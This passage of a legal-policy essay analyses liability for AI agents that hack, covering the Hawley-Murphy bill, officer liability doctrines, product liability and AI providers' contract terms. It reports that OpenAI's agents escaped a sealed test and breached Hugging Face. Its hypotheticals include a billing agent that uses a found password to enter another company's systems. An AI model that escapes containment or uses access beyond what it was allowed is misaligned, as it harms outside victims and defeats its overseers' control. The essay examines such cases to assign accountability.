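Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the September Senate hearing that OpenAI's conduct would look criminal under this approach if people had done what the agents did. According to Johnson, Ohm said the reports on the breach would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intentions to the company.

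On the better reading of the bill, prosecutors would look for the required mental state in a human employee. Suppose an engineer knows that an agent has escaped from two tests, recognizes that it will probably escape again, and starts a third test to meet a deadline. If the agent then breaks into a bank's computers, the engineer was reckless while doing the company's work, so the company could be guilty too.

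A company can't go to prison, so the usual punishment is a fine. Under general federal sentencing law, the maximum for a felony is $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. If a break-in cost its victims $30 million, the fine could reach $60 million. A judge could also order the company to compensate the victims and put it on probation, with conditions such as outside monitoring.

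Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed going further at the state level. If a company's chatbot takes part in a crime, his plan would let courts fine the company, appoint monitors and, in some cases, suspend the business, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.

### When an executive is personally guilty

Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", but MeriTalk's description of the provisions doesn't mention executives. Unless the bill's text has a provision specific to them, executives would be liable only under the general rules that apply to everyone.

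Under the main rule, people who take part in a crime are guilty of it even if they were doing their jobs. In *United States v. Wise* (1962), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could charge a corporate officer who had knowingly authorized, ordered or helped to carry out an antitrust violation. A chief executive who read about an agent's two escapes and ordered staff to run it again without fixing the problem could be guilty under the same rule. One who never heard about the escapes probably wouldn't be, even if a better-run company would have reported them to its chief executive.

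This rule would expose the engineers and managers closest to the agent more than top executives. In the Hugging Face case, the on-call staff who handled the June alert may have known much more than the executives did. If liability depended on personal involvement, top executives would have some reason to stay uninformed.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is meant to prevent this. It makes executives guilty of some offenses because they had the authority to prevent them and failed to, even if they didn't take part. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases under food and drug law:

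- In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company had repackaged drugs and shipped some that were mislabeled or too weak. The Court upheld the conviction of its president, although there was no proof that he had known about the shipments.
- In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found rodents in a warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They wrote to its president, John Park, who relied on his staff to fix the problem, but a later inspection found that the rodents were still there. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. It said an executive could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to do so.

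Park's fine was only $250, but the doctrine can lead to prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, even though prosecutors hadn't shown that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine probably wouldn't apply to the Hawley-Murphy bill unless Congress wrote it in. The food and drug offense in those cases was a misdemeanor that required no guilty mental state, but both of the bill's offenses would require one. Courts are also reluctant to drop that requirement when the penalty is severe. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court cited a possible ten-year sentence as one reason to require proof that the defendant knew his rifle could fire automatically.

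Congress can also extend the doctrine explicitly, as it did in the Clean Water Act, whose criminal provisions define "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". If the bill used the same phrase in its developer provision, Murphy's statement would be much closer to the truth. Prosecutors could then argue that a chief executive was guilty for having the authority to require better safeguards and not using it. Courts would still have to decide whether the executive personally needed reason to know what the agent could do.

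Without such a phrase, his statement is an exaggeration. The head of an AI company could go to prison under the bill only if prosecutors could connect that person to the decisions that led to the hack.

### The objection to crime without intent

Critics of the bill can appeal to an old principle that people shouldn't be convicted of a crime unless they meant to do wrong. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which involved a man who collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge hadn't let the jury consider whether he intended to steal.

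Imprisoning an engineer for an agent's hack would seem similarly unfair if the engineer had only meant to run a test. It might also do little to prevent such hacks, since people can't be deterred by a risk they haven't noticed. The threat of prison could discourage careful people from working on safety testing, which sometimes requires running dangerous agents.

Supporters can reply that many existing crimes don't require intent to cause harm. The CFAA punishes reckless damage, though only after an intentional break-in. Under federal law, a grossly negligent killing can be involuntary manslaughter, and the Clean Water Act makes it a crime to pollute a river through ordinary negligence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), an appeals court upheld a six-month prison sentence for a railroad supervisor in Alaska after a worker on his project ruptured an oil pipeline with a backhoe. The supervisor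 was off duty and at home, but the jury found that he had negligently failed to protect the pipeline.

Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times by way of comparison that people who keep a tiger and don't lock its cage are responsible for what it does, because they knew what it could do even if they didn't intend it.

The reply works well for the operator provision if courts judge the operator's own recklessness, because an operator who recognized a serious risk and ignored it made a blameworthy choice. The reply is weaker for the developer provision, which could punish an engineer for carelessness alone. Manslaughter and pollution laws sometimes punish carelessness too, but they protect lives and the environment, while many hacks cause only financial loss.

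Congress could address most of the objection by keeping "reason to know" as the standard for civil suits and requiring proof of actual knowledge or recklessness before anyone went to prison. Hawley proposed something close to this in his op-ed.

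## Hawley's argument that AI agents are products

Hawley's main argument for the bill is that AI companies should pay for the harm their products do, as other manufacturers must. This is a good reason to let victims sue developers. But product liability doesn't send anyone to prison, and it normally applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed. It therefore fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

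### The September 30 hearing

Hawley set out the argument at the hearing he chaired on September 30, 2026, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". According to the official page, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), it took place before the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Five witnesses testified:

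- Chris Painter, METR's president, described the breach and asked companies and the government to publish more about agents' abilities, safeguards and failures.
- Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He wanted Congress to make developers give independent researchers the same access as employees.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. He warned that AI companies are handing over their own research to AI systems.
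- Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described how attackers use AI against utilities.
- Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, discussed who should be liable.

Sam Altman's absence is weak evidence that OpenAI was avoiding questions. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived on a Friday, five days before the hearing. Its spokesperson also told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Hawley had also written to Altman about the subcommittee's plans for an investigation and asked 16 questions, with answers due on October 1.

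Hawley's case at the hearing can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI agent is a product.
2. Companies have to pay when their faulty products cause harm.
3. AI companies themselves say that their products may be out of control.
4. AI companies should therefore pay for the harm their agents cause.

Hawley wasn't consistent about when a company should pay. Krishnan quotes him referring to "a faulty product", which suggests that a victim would have to prove a defect. He also spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way", which would require proof of a guilty state of mind. Liu reported a third version, "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, that is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it did nothing wrong. A careful developer whose agent hacked a bank would probably win under a recklessness standard and lose under strict liability.

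### Whether an agent is a product

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed commercially, and an agent isn't tangible. Customers also tend to rent agents over the internet, which looks more like buying a service. People harmed by a service generally have to prove negligence.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a woman whose son had been murdered sued over an algorithm that New Jersey courts used to decide whom to release before trial. The suspect was free at the time of the murder. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed.

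The leading case on the other side is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal district court in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed.

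That distinction should help people harmed by agents. A chatbot's maker can argue that the harm came from words, which raises free-speech questions, but an agent that logs in with a stolen password isn't expressing an idea. Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. Victims could use a similar theory to sue a company whose model runs inside another company's agent.

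But *Garcia* is a limited precedent. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow a district judge. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It also lets people claim for destroyed or corrupted data, provided they didn't use the data for work. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face.

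An American court could reasonably treat a commercial agent as a product, and Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence. The Hugging Face breach is harder to treat as a product liability case, because product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute things, and OpenAI was running these agents in its own tests. It sold one of the two models involved, but not in the form it was testing. If a carmaker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a pedestrian, the natural claim is that the company ran the test carelessly, not that it sold a defective car.

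### Which harms manufacturers pay for

Manufacturers don't pay for all the harm their products cause. Someone who cuts a finger on a sharp kitchen knife usually can't sue the company that made it. The victim has to show that the product was defective, and American law recognizes three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. A design defect affects every copy of a product. Most courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost, and some also ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about.

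Suppose a hospital's billing agent finds an insurer's password in an old email and uses it to enter the insurer's computers. The insurer could argue that the design was defective because the developer could cheaply have limited the agent to the hospital's own passwords. It could also argue that the developer knew about this behavior and should have warned the hospital. The insurer would have trouble proving a manufacturing defect, since every copy of the agent might have done the same.

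In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) acknowledged that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects doesn't fit AI neatly, but argued for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help victims a great deal, because they wouldn't have to show that the developer was careless. But a developer could reply that it chose the data deliberately, which makes poor data look more like a design defect.

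Product liability for agents would therefore usually be less strict than its reputation suggests. In a negligence case, victims have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognized injury, as Aaron Rieke told the panel that Keith covered. A design-defect case is about the product rather than the company's behavior, but comparing the design with a safer alternative means weighing costs and benefits much as the Hand formula does.

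Product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property, and courts are reluctant to let victims recover purely financial losses. Hawley's two examples at the hearing were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank so that people can't get their money. A patient injured because the emergency room went down would have a conventional claim. The bank's customers probably wouldn't if they had lost only money or time. In this respect the CFAA is a better basis for Hawley's plan, because its definition of "loss" covers financial costs.

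Product liability has a major advantage over contract law because victims don't need to have bought the product. Hacking victims are often strangers to the developer and had no chance to negotiate a contract. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that Americans used to assign responsibility for harm mainly through contracts, and it criticizes the move away from that system. But *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* concedes that supporters of liability have a point even about customers, who can negotiate. It asks whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risk of errors by AI systems.

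### Products that their makers can't control

According to LaCasse, Hawley told the hearing that AI executives say "our product is out of control" and then deny responsibility for it. Hawley was paraphrasing, not quoting an executive, but there is good evidence for the first part of his claim. OpenAI has admitted that its agents escaped from a sealed test environment. LaCasse also reported that the witnesses mostly agreed that developers would become unable to control the most advanced systems, even during testing.

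Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave the most detailed warning, putting the chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He expected the companies to have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, and the humans in charge to rely on explanations written by AI. If he is right, liability that depends on what people at a company knew about an agent will be harder to enforce, because their knowledge will be harder to prove.

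A company that admits it can't fully control its agents would struggle to claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. But the admission could help the company in a design-defect case, because if nobody knows how to build a capable agent that never hacks, the victim may be unable to point to a safer design. Courts have long accepted that some useful products are unavoidably unsafe. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but was better than the disease. The victim's best reply would be that a safer alternative existed, such as giving the agent fewer passwords or testing it with no route to the internet.

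*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes a doctrine separate from product liability, which imposes strict liability for unusual activities that create a high risk of harm despite reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the classic example. Ordinary use of agents probably wouldn't qualify, because it is too common. Running thousands of agents on hacking tests with some safeguards off is much less common, so the doctrine may suit the Hugging Face breach better than product liability. But the Restatement limits the doctrine to physical harm, and Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial.

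*Insuring emerging risks* also suggests that courts could extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers pay for harm their employees wrongfully cause on the job. In the billing example, the hospital might then have to pay the insurer, because the agent was doing the hospital's work. Calling the agent a product instead shifts attention to the company that built it. Hawley's comparison therefore affects both whether anyone pays and who pays.

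### What Paul Ohm proposed

Ohm told the senators that victims could already use state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and the sale of defective products. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations, Roll Call reported. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also argued that traditional doctrines still work for AI, even though it can be hard to trace a harm to a human's mistake. Herbosch wanted targeted refinements to tort law instead of an overhaul. Herbosch compared the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether the treatment or the illness harmed the patient.

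Ohm also pointed to consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, generally without having to prove that a company meant any harm. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security, so it could plausibly use it against a company that ran dangerous agents without adequate controls. A company might be acting deceptively if it advertised an agent as unable to leave its assigned systems, knowing that the agent could. But victims can't sue under the FTC Act, so they would depend on the FTC or on similar state laws.

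He was more doubtful about criminal law. He thought it had a role, but said the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. This is a good reason to begin with civil liability, where a victim can often win by proving carelessness.

Liu reported that Ohm expected confusing rulings under existing law and preferred clearer legislation. The common law is flexible, but judges develop it one dispute at a time, and the results can differ from state to state. Cases that settle, as *Garcia* did, may leave the main question unanswered.

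He made two proposals on liability. First, Congress could amend the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers (roughly, the operators) for damages and losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. The CFAA already lets victims sue, so the amendment would add little unless it also removed the need to prove an intentional break-in. LaCasse doesn't report what victims would have to prove instead, but the Hawley-Murphy bill, as reported, specifies this for developers.

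Ohm's second proposal was strict liability for the worst harms. If an agent shut down a hospital's emergency room and a patient died, the family would have to prove that the agent caused the death, but not that anyone had been careless. The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that its safeguards were as good as any other developer's.

Reports differ on how far this would go. LaCasse described it as covering serious physical injury and death, while Liu also listed damage to critical infrastructure. The federal government counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including health care, financial services and information technology, so a law covering all of them could apply strict liability to most serious hacks, perhaps even the one on Hugging Face. One federal statute uses a much narrower definition that might exclude a single bank or hospital, because it is limited to systems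 so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health.

The research group LawAI had made a similar recommendation about attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It argued that a small group of attackers who cause a disaster won't have enough money to compensate the victims, so developers and some deployers should be responsible. The argument about compensation is strong, but the recommendation would hold developers responsible for crimes that other people chose to commit, even if the developers took every reasonable precaution.

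In a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article, Ramakrishnan gave a qualified defense of negligence as a way to govern the development and release of large general-purpose models. An advantage of negligence is that courts treat careful companies differently from careless ones. However, judges and juries must decide what careful AI development looks like, and even the leading companies are still working that out. Strict liability for deaths and serious injuries, with a fault standard for everything else, seems a reasonable compromise because it would apply the harshest rule only where victims have the strongest claim to compensation.

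### How the bill differs from the argument

The Hawley-Murphy bill doesn't treat agents as products. According to MeriTalk's summary, liability depends on what operators and developers did and knew, and the bill covers only hacking. It wouldn't apply if a hospital's agent used its own valid login to alter a prescription and poisoned a patient, although product liability deals with that kind of harm.

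In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had already introduced a bill that does follow this argument. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The concern at the time was chatbots. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

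| | AI Agent Accountability Act, as reported | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hacking by AI agents | Harm from AI systems in general |
| When developers are liable | They lack reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Their product's design, warnings or condition is defective |
| When operators are liable | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss | In some cases, including when the developer can't pay |
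| Criminal penalties | Yes | No |

The AI LEAD Act also covers cases where a victim can't collect from the developer, which MeriTalk's summary of the newer bill doesn't mention. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. If the developer of the hospital's billing agent were an overseas company with no presence in the United States, the hospital could have to pay what the developer would have owed. The hospital could then try to recover that money from the developer, but it might have no more success than the victim would have had. The act would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

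The two bills could work together, with one covering defective AI products in general and the other punishing the worst conduct in hacking cases. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reported that a House Democrat also released draft legislation on October 7 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

Hawley's comparison with other manufacturers doesn't explain why the newer bill needs criminal penalties. Companies that sell defective products usually pay damages, and prosecutions over a product's design are rare. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto whose fuel tank had caught fire in a collision. The comparison also doesn't explain why the person using a faulty product should face prosecution, as operators would under the bill. The bill is a hacking law that borrows some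 ideas from product liability, and Murphy's reasoning fits its criminal penalties and its treatment of operators better. He argued that because "hacking is a crime", the companies and executives responsible for agents should answer for it.

### The getaway-car objection

RedState's comparison with suing a carmaker over a getaway car responds to this part of the argument. The site also accused Hawley of "blaming the sword for the hand that wields it". Its example was hackers in China who had posed as Trump administration officials to trick people into giving up information. It would be strange to blame the maker of the hackers' email software for this.

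Gaudette's testimony included a similar case, the AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette told the senators that AI was mostly making familiar attacks faster and easier, not producing new ones. When agents help human criminals in this way, the comparison with a getaway car is reasonably fair, even though AI companies have more control than carmakers.

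In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, no person chose the company as a target. OpenAI had told its agents to attack test systems. The breach is more like a self-driving car crashing through a stranger's fence to take a shortcut. Few people would object to suing the car's maker, since there is no robber to blame and the fence's owner did nothing wrong.

Federal gun law makes a similar distinction. A 2005 act protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. It still allows some claims over defective designs, but not when someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, because the law then treats the shooter as the only legal cause of the harm. Congress could write a comparable exception for developers whose customers deliberately use an agent to hack, perhaps only if the developer had reasonable safeguards. This would answer most of RedState's objection without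 protecting a company whose agent hacked someone on its own.

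## How AI providers' contracts pass liability to business customers

Even if a court holds an AI company liable for a hack, the company's contract may require a business customer to pay. The law firm Dickinson Wright warned in November 2026 that one of the biggest AI developers had updated its Commercial Terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, just as Congress was considering making developers liable.

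A clause like this divides costs between the two companies that agreed to it. It doesn't stop a victim from suing either company or a prosecutor from charging them. But it can determine who ultimately pays, so customers could bear some of the liability that the Hawley-Murphy bill would put on developers.

### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

The developer was almost certainly Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a matching clause, under which customers would be "solely responsible" for the risks of Meta's AI features and the content they produce. The terms cover any business use of Meta's products, and a business would have accepted them by continuing to use its account.

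Meta shared the update in mid-October, about two weeks after the senators announced their bill. The Express Tribune's *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (2026) gives October 19 as the date, but Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* reports that a Meta spokesman defended a revised version on October 17.

There is no evidence that the bill prompted the change. According to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), Meta said it was moving its existing terms on AI-generated ads into its main contract. The earlier wording made advertisers responsible for what the AI produced, but only when they chose to use it. The new clause would also have covered features that Meta itself switched on. Agencies had complained that Meta's tools were translating text and adding images to live ads without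 permission.

The clause never took effect. Engadget's *Meta is delaying its controversial new business terms amid scraping concerns* reported that Meta had postponed the new terms from October 30 to November 20. Meta then paused the update on November 6, three days before Dickinson Wright's article appeared. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the older terms remain in force. Most of the backlash was about a different clause, which would have let Meta collect content from businesses' websites, so the episode doesn't show that customers can defeat a liability clause by complaining.

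Meta's separate Business AI Terms were not among the documents it paused. Those terms require customers to indemnify Meta, that is, to cover its losses and legal fees, when someone brings a claim over a customer's AI agent. If an agent on WhatsApp misstates a shop's refund policy, the shop may have to compensate the buyer and pay Meta's legal fees.

### What the major providers' terms have in common

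OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all decline responsibility in their standard terms for how customers use or act on their AI's output, according to Reworked, a website about workplace technology.

| Type of term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for use | Makes the customer bear the consequences of using the AI's output | Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use what its Copilot assistant produces |
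| Warranty disclaimer | Avoids any promise that the AI will work correctly | OpenAI supplies its services "as is" |
| Liability cap | Limits how much the customer can recover from the provider | Providers typically set the cap at the previous 12 months' fees |
| Excluded losses | Rules out some kinds of loss completely | All four exclude consequential losses, which often include lost profits |
| Indemnity | Makes one party cover outsiders' claims against the other | All four have offered to cover some copyright claims against customers |

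Providers wrote many of these terms for software that produces text or images, but the terms matter more for agents. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that a warning not to rely on an AI's output extends to an agent's actions. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the customer usually bears the loss unless it has negotiated hard for better terms.

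The providers' indemnities would rarely help customers after a hack, because they mainly cover intellectual property. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes the one Anthropic introduced in January 2024, which covered claims over patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyright, but not claims arising from willful misconduct, violations of law or uses that broke Anthropic's rules. A bank's lawsuit over a break-in wouldn't normally include a covered claim. It might if the agent had copied the bank's trade secrets, but Anthropic could then cite the exclusion for violations of law.

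Anthropic has since replaced those terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a machine-written summary, says the version in use in May 2026 dates from June 2025. According to the summary, Anthropic can suspend a customer's access over a security problem without being liable for the consequences. A hospital that lost its billing agent during an investigation would therefore have little chance of recovering the cost of the disruption.

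Customers may also be held responsible for what their own users do. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a business with a public chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude could breach Anthropic's usage policy because of how the public uses the chatbot. If Anthropic still excludes prohibited uses from its indemnity, the business could lose that protection because a member of the public misused the chatbot.

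OpenAI went further in November with its ChatGPT Business Hub, which offers businesses data on how they appear in ChatGPT. The original terms appeared to make businesses give up some legal claims unrelated to the product. OpenAI rewrote them on November 18, hours after a reporter asked about them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Businesses still release OpenAI from certain claims arising from their Business Agent, a chatbot for their own customers. Lawyers described the remaining restrictions differently, and one thought a business could still sue for money.

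### The limits of a contract

*AI Agent Liability*, by the Australian firm Astris Law, explains that a provider's terms bind the provider and its customer, but not the customer's own customers or a regulator. The firm cites a case in which an Australian court ordered the travel site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties for conduct that included how its algorithm ranked hotels. A company hacked by an agent has never agreed to the provider's liability cap, so it can sue for its full loss. The terms don't bind prosecutors or attorneys general either, and an indemnity can't transfer an executive's prison sentence to someone else.

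Courts also refuse to enforce some terms between the parties themselves. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a company can't use a contract to escape liability for harm it causes intentionally or recklessly. California's Civil Code also bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company can't even limit its damages for willful injury.

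The Hawley-Murphy bill could weaken some providers' terms even though it doesn't mention contracts. A developer that fails to install reasonable safeguards may now be merely negligent, but under the bill it could be violating federal law. A customer suing under a contract governed by California law could then argue that the developer can't disclaim responsibility for the violation. Courts might still enforce a cap on damages, since a limit on damages for negligence is easier to defend than a complete exemption.

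Indemnities raise a slightly different problem, because the victim gets paid but the wrongdoer passes the cost to someone else. California law voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), a federal appeals court refused to let a stock underwriter collect on an indemnity after it had knowingly taken part in a misleading offering. The court thought enforcing the indemnity would make underwriters less careful.

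A developer that knowingly ran a dangerous agent without safeguards would probably lose under the same reasoning. But the bill would also cover developers that only had *reason to know* what their agents could do. Those developers are less blameworthy, so courts would be more willing to let them pass on the cost. Many state courts would first check whether the indemnity clearly covers the provider's own negligence, and a vague promise to cover claims "arising from use of the service" might not be enough.

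A customer can also argue that it never agreed to a new clause. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) discusses *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), in which a phone company posted new terms on its website without telling customers. The Ninth Circuit held that a customer who didn't know about the changes couldn't have accepted them. A provider can avoid this by emailing customers the new terms and making them tick a box to accept them.

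Legislatures can override contracts more directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, lets people reverse some mistaken transactions with automated systems. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that companies can't remove this right with a disclaimer.

### Who would pay for a $4 million hack

Suppose a hospital pays an AI company $200,000 a year for a billing agent. The agent finds an old password and breaks into a payment processor's computers, causing $4 million in losses, not counting legal fees. The contract caps the AI company's liability to the hospital at one year's fees. It also requires the hospital to indemnify the AI company against any claim arising from the agent, including claims based on the AI company's own negligence.

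| Outcome | Payment processor bears | Hospital pays | AI company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current law:** the processor can't prove a claim against anyone | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
| **Current law:** the hospital is liable and recovers the maximum under the cap | $0 | $3.8 million | $200,000 |
| **With the bill:** the AI company is liable and the indemnity is valid | $0 | $4 million | $0 |
| **With the bill:** the AI company is liable and the indemnity is invalid | $0 | $0 | $4 million |
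| **With the bill:** the indemnity is valid, but the hospital can pay only $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $3 million |

If the victim sues the hospital, the cap limits what the hospital can recover from the AI company to $200,000. The hospital might not recover even that much, because it would have to show that the AI company broke the contract, and a company that supplied its agent "as is" promised very little. If the victim sues the AI company instead, the indemnity passes the liability to the hospital.

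The bill would mainly improve the payment processor's chance of recovering its losses. Under current law, the processor would struggle to prove an intentional break-in, and a negligence claim might fail because its losses are purely financial. The bill would let it sue the AI company for lacking reasonable safeguards.

But the bill could leave the hospital worse off. If the processor had no valid claim under current law, the hospital would pay nothing. Under the bill, the AI company could become liable and pass the whole $4 million cost on to the hospital, even if the hospital had done nothing wrong. This would defeat much of the purpose of a provision aimed at developers.

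The AI company would still have some reason to be careful, because it would have to pay the victim first and then collect from its customer, who might dispute the indemnity or go bankrupt. A large AI company whose customers are mostly small businesses couldn't count on them to cover the cost of a major hack.

### How Congress could limit these clauses

MeriTalk's summary of the Hawley-Murphy bill doesn't mention caps, disclaimers or indemnities. If the final text doesn't either, courts will have to decide case by case whether enforcing a clause would undermine the law.

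The cap in the example would be easy to challenge under the AI LEAD Act, which bans unreasonable limits on a developer's liability, because $200,000 is only 5% of the loss. An indemnity is harder to classify. It doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim, so the developer could argue that it isn't a limit on liability. The hospital would reply that it has the same effect on the developer's finances as a limit would.

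Congress addressed a similar problem in the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste cleanup. The owner of a contaminated site can't transfer its liability by contract, so the government can still pursue the owner, but the owner can arrange for another company to reimburse it. A similar rule for AI agents would protect victims, but developers could still make customers reimburse them. To protect customers as well, Congress could prohibit developers from collecting an indemnity for their own failure to use reasonable safeguards.

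### Insurers' AI exclusions

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, so a hospital that accepts the risk may not be insured against it. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that would apply to almost any use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. These would probably apply to an agent built around a language model, since such a model generates text and code.

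Even if the hospital's insurance policy has no AI exclusion, it may not cover the indemnity. Liability policies often exclude obligations that a company has only because it agreed to them in a contract, though exceptions vary by policy. An insurer could cover the hospital's own negligence and still refuse to pay the AI company's indemnity claim.

Cyber insurance may be more useful, but it is designed mainly for attacks on the policyholder. Many policies also cover outsiders' claims after the policyholder's security fails. The hospital could argue that losing control of its agent was a security failure, but the insurer might reply that nobody had breached the hospital's systems. Insurance is also unlikely to help with the worst conduct, since California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's willful acts.

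In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering specialist cover for certain losses from malfunctioning AI tools through a start-up called Armilla. A customer would need to check that such a policy covers damage to other people's computers, and not just the cost of a chatbot's wrong answers.

### Which side should bear the risk

Providers have a reasonable case for passing on some of the cost. The customer chooses the agent's task, decides which passwords it gets and can require an employee to approve its actions. A provider with thousands of customers can't check whether each has left an administrator's password in an old email.

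A provider that accepted liability would also have to charge more. If the hospital's agent had a 1% chance each year of causing a $4 million loss, the expected annual cost would be $40,000, or a fifth of the fee. With higher prices, careful customers would partly subsidize careless ones.

Customers reply that they can't inspect the model. National Law Review points out that Meta builds and controls the AI, while its customers have the least insight into how it behaves. A provider also sees incidents across all its customers, so it may know that an agent tends to misuse passwords long before any one customer finds out. The providers' argument about control is especially weak when a provider turns on a feature that the customer didn't request, as Meta's clause would have allowed.

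The fairest division of liability would follow what each side can control. A hospital should pay if it gave a billing agent unnecessary access to a payment system, and the AI company should pay if its agent bypassed a properly set limit. A clause that makes the customer responsible in both cases ignores this difference. Such a clause is easier to justify for a large company that has its own security team and could negotiate the terms than for a small clinic that clicked "accept".

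### What customers can negotiate

Large customers can sometimes get better terms, and providers adapt their contracts for some buyers. Anthropic offers federal agencies a special version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* and schools a separate contract, the *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*. Federal agencies have an unusual advantage in negotiations because federal law generally forbids them to promise an unlimited indemnity.

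A business worried about hacking could ask for several changes:

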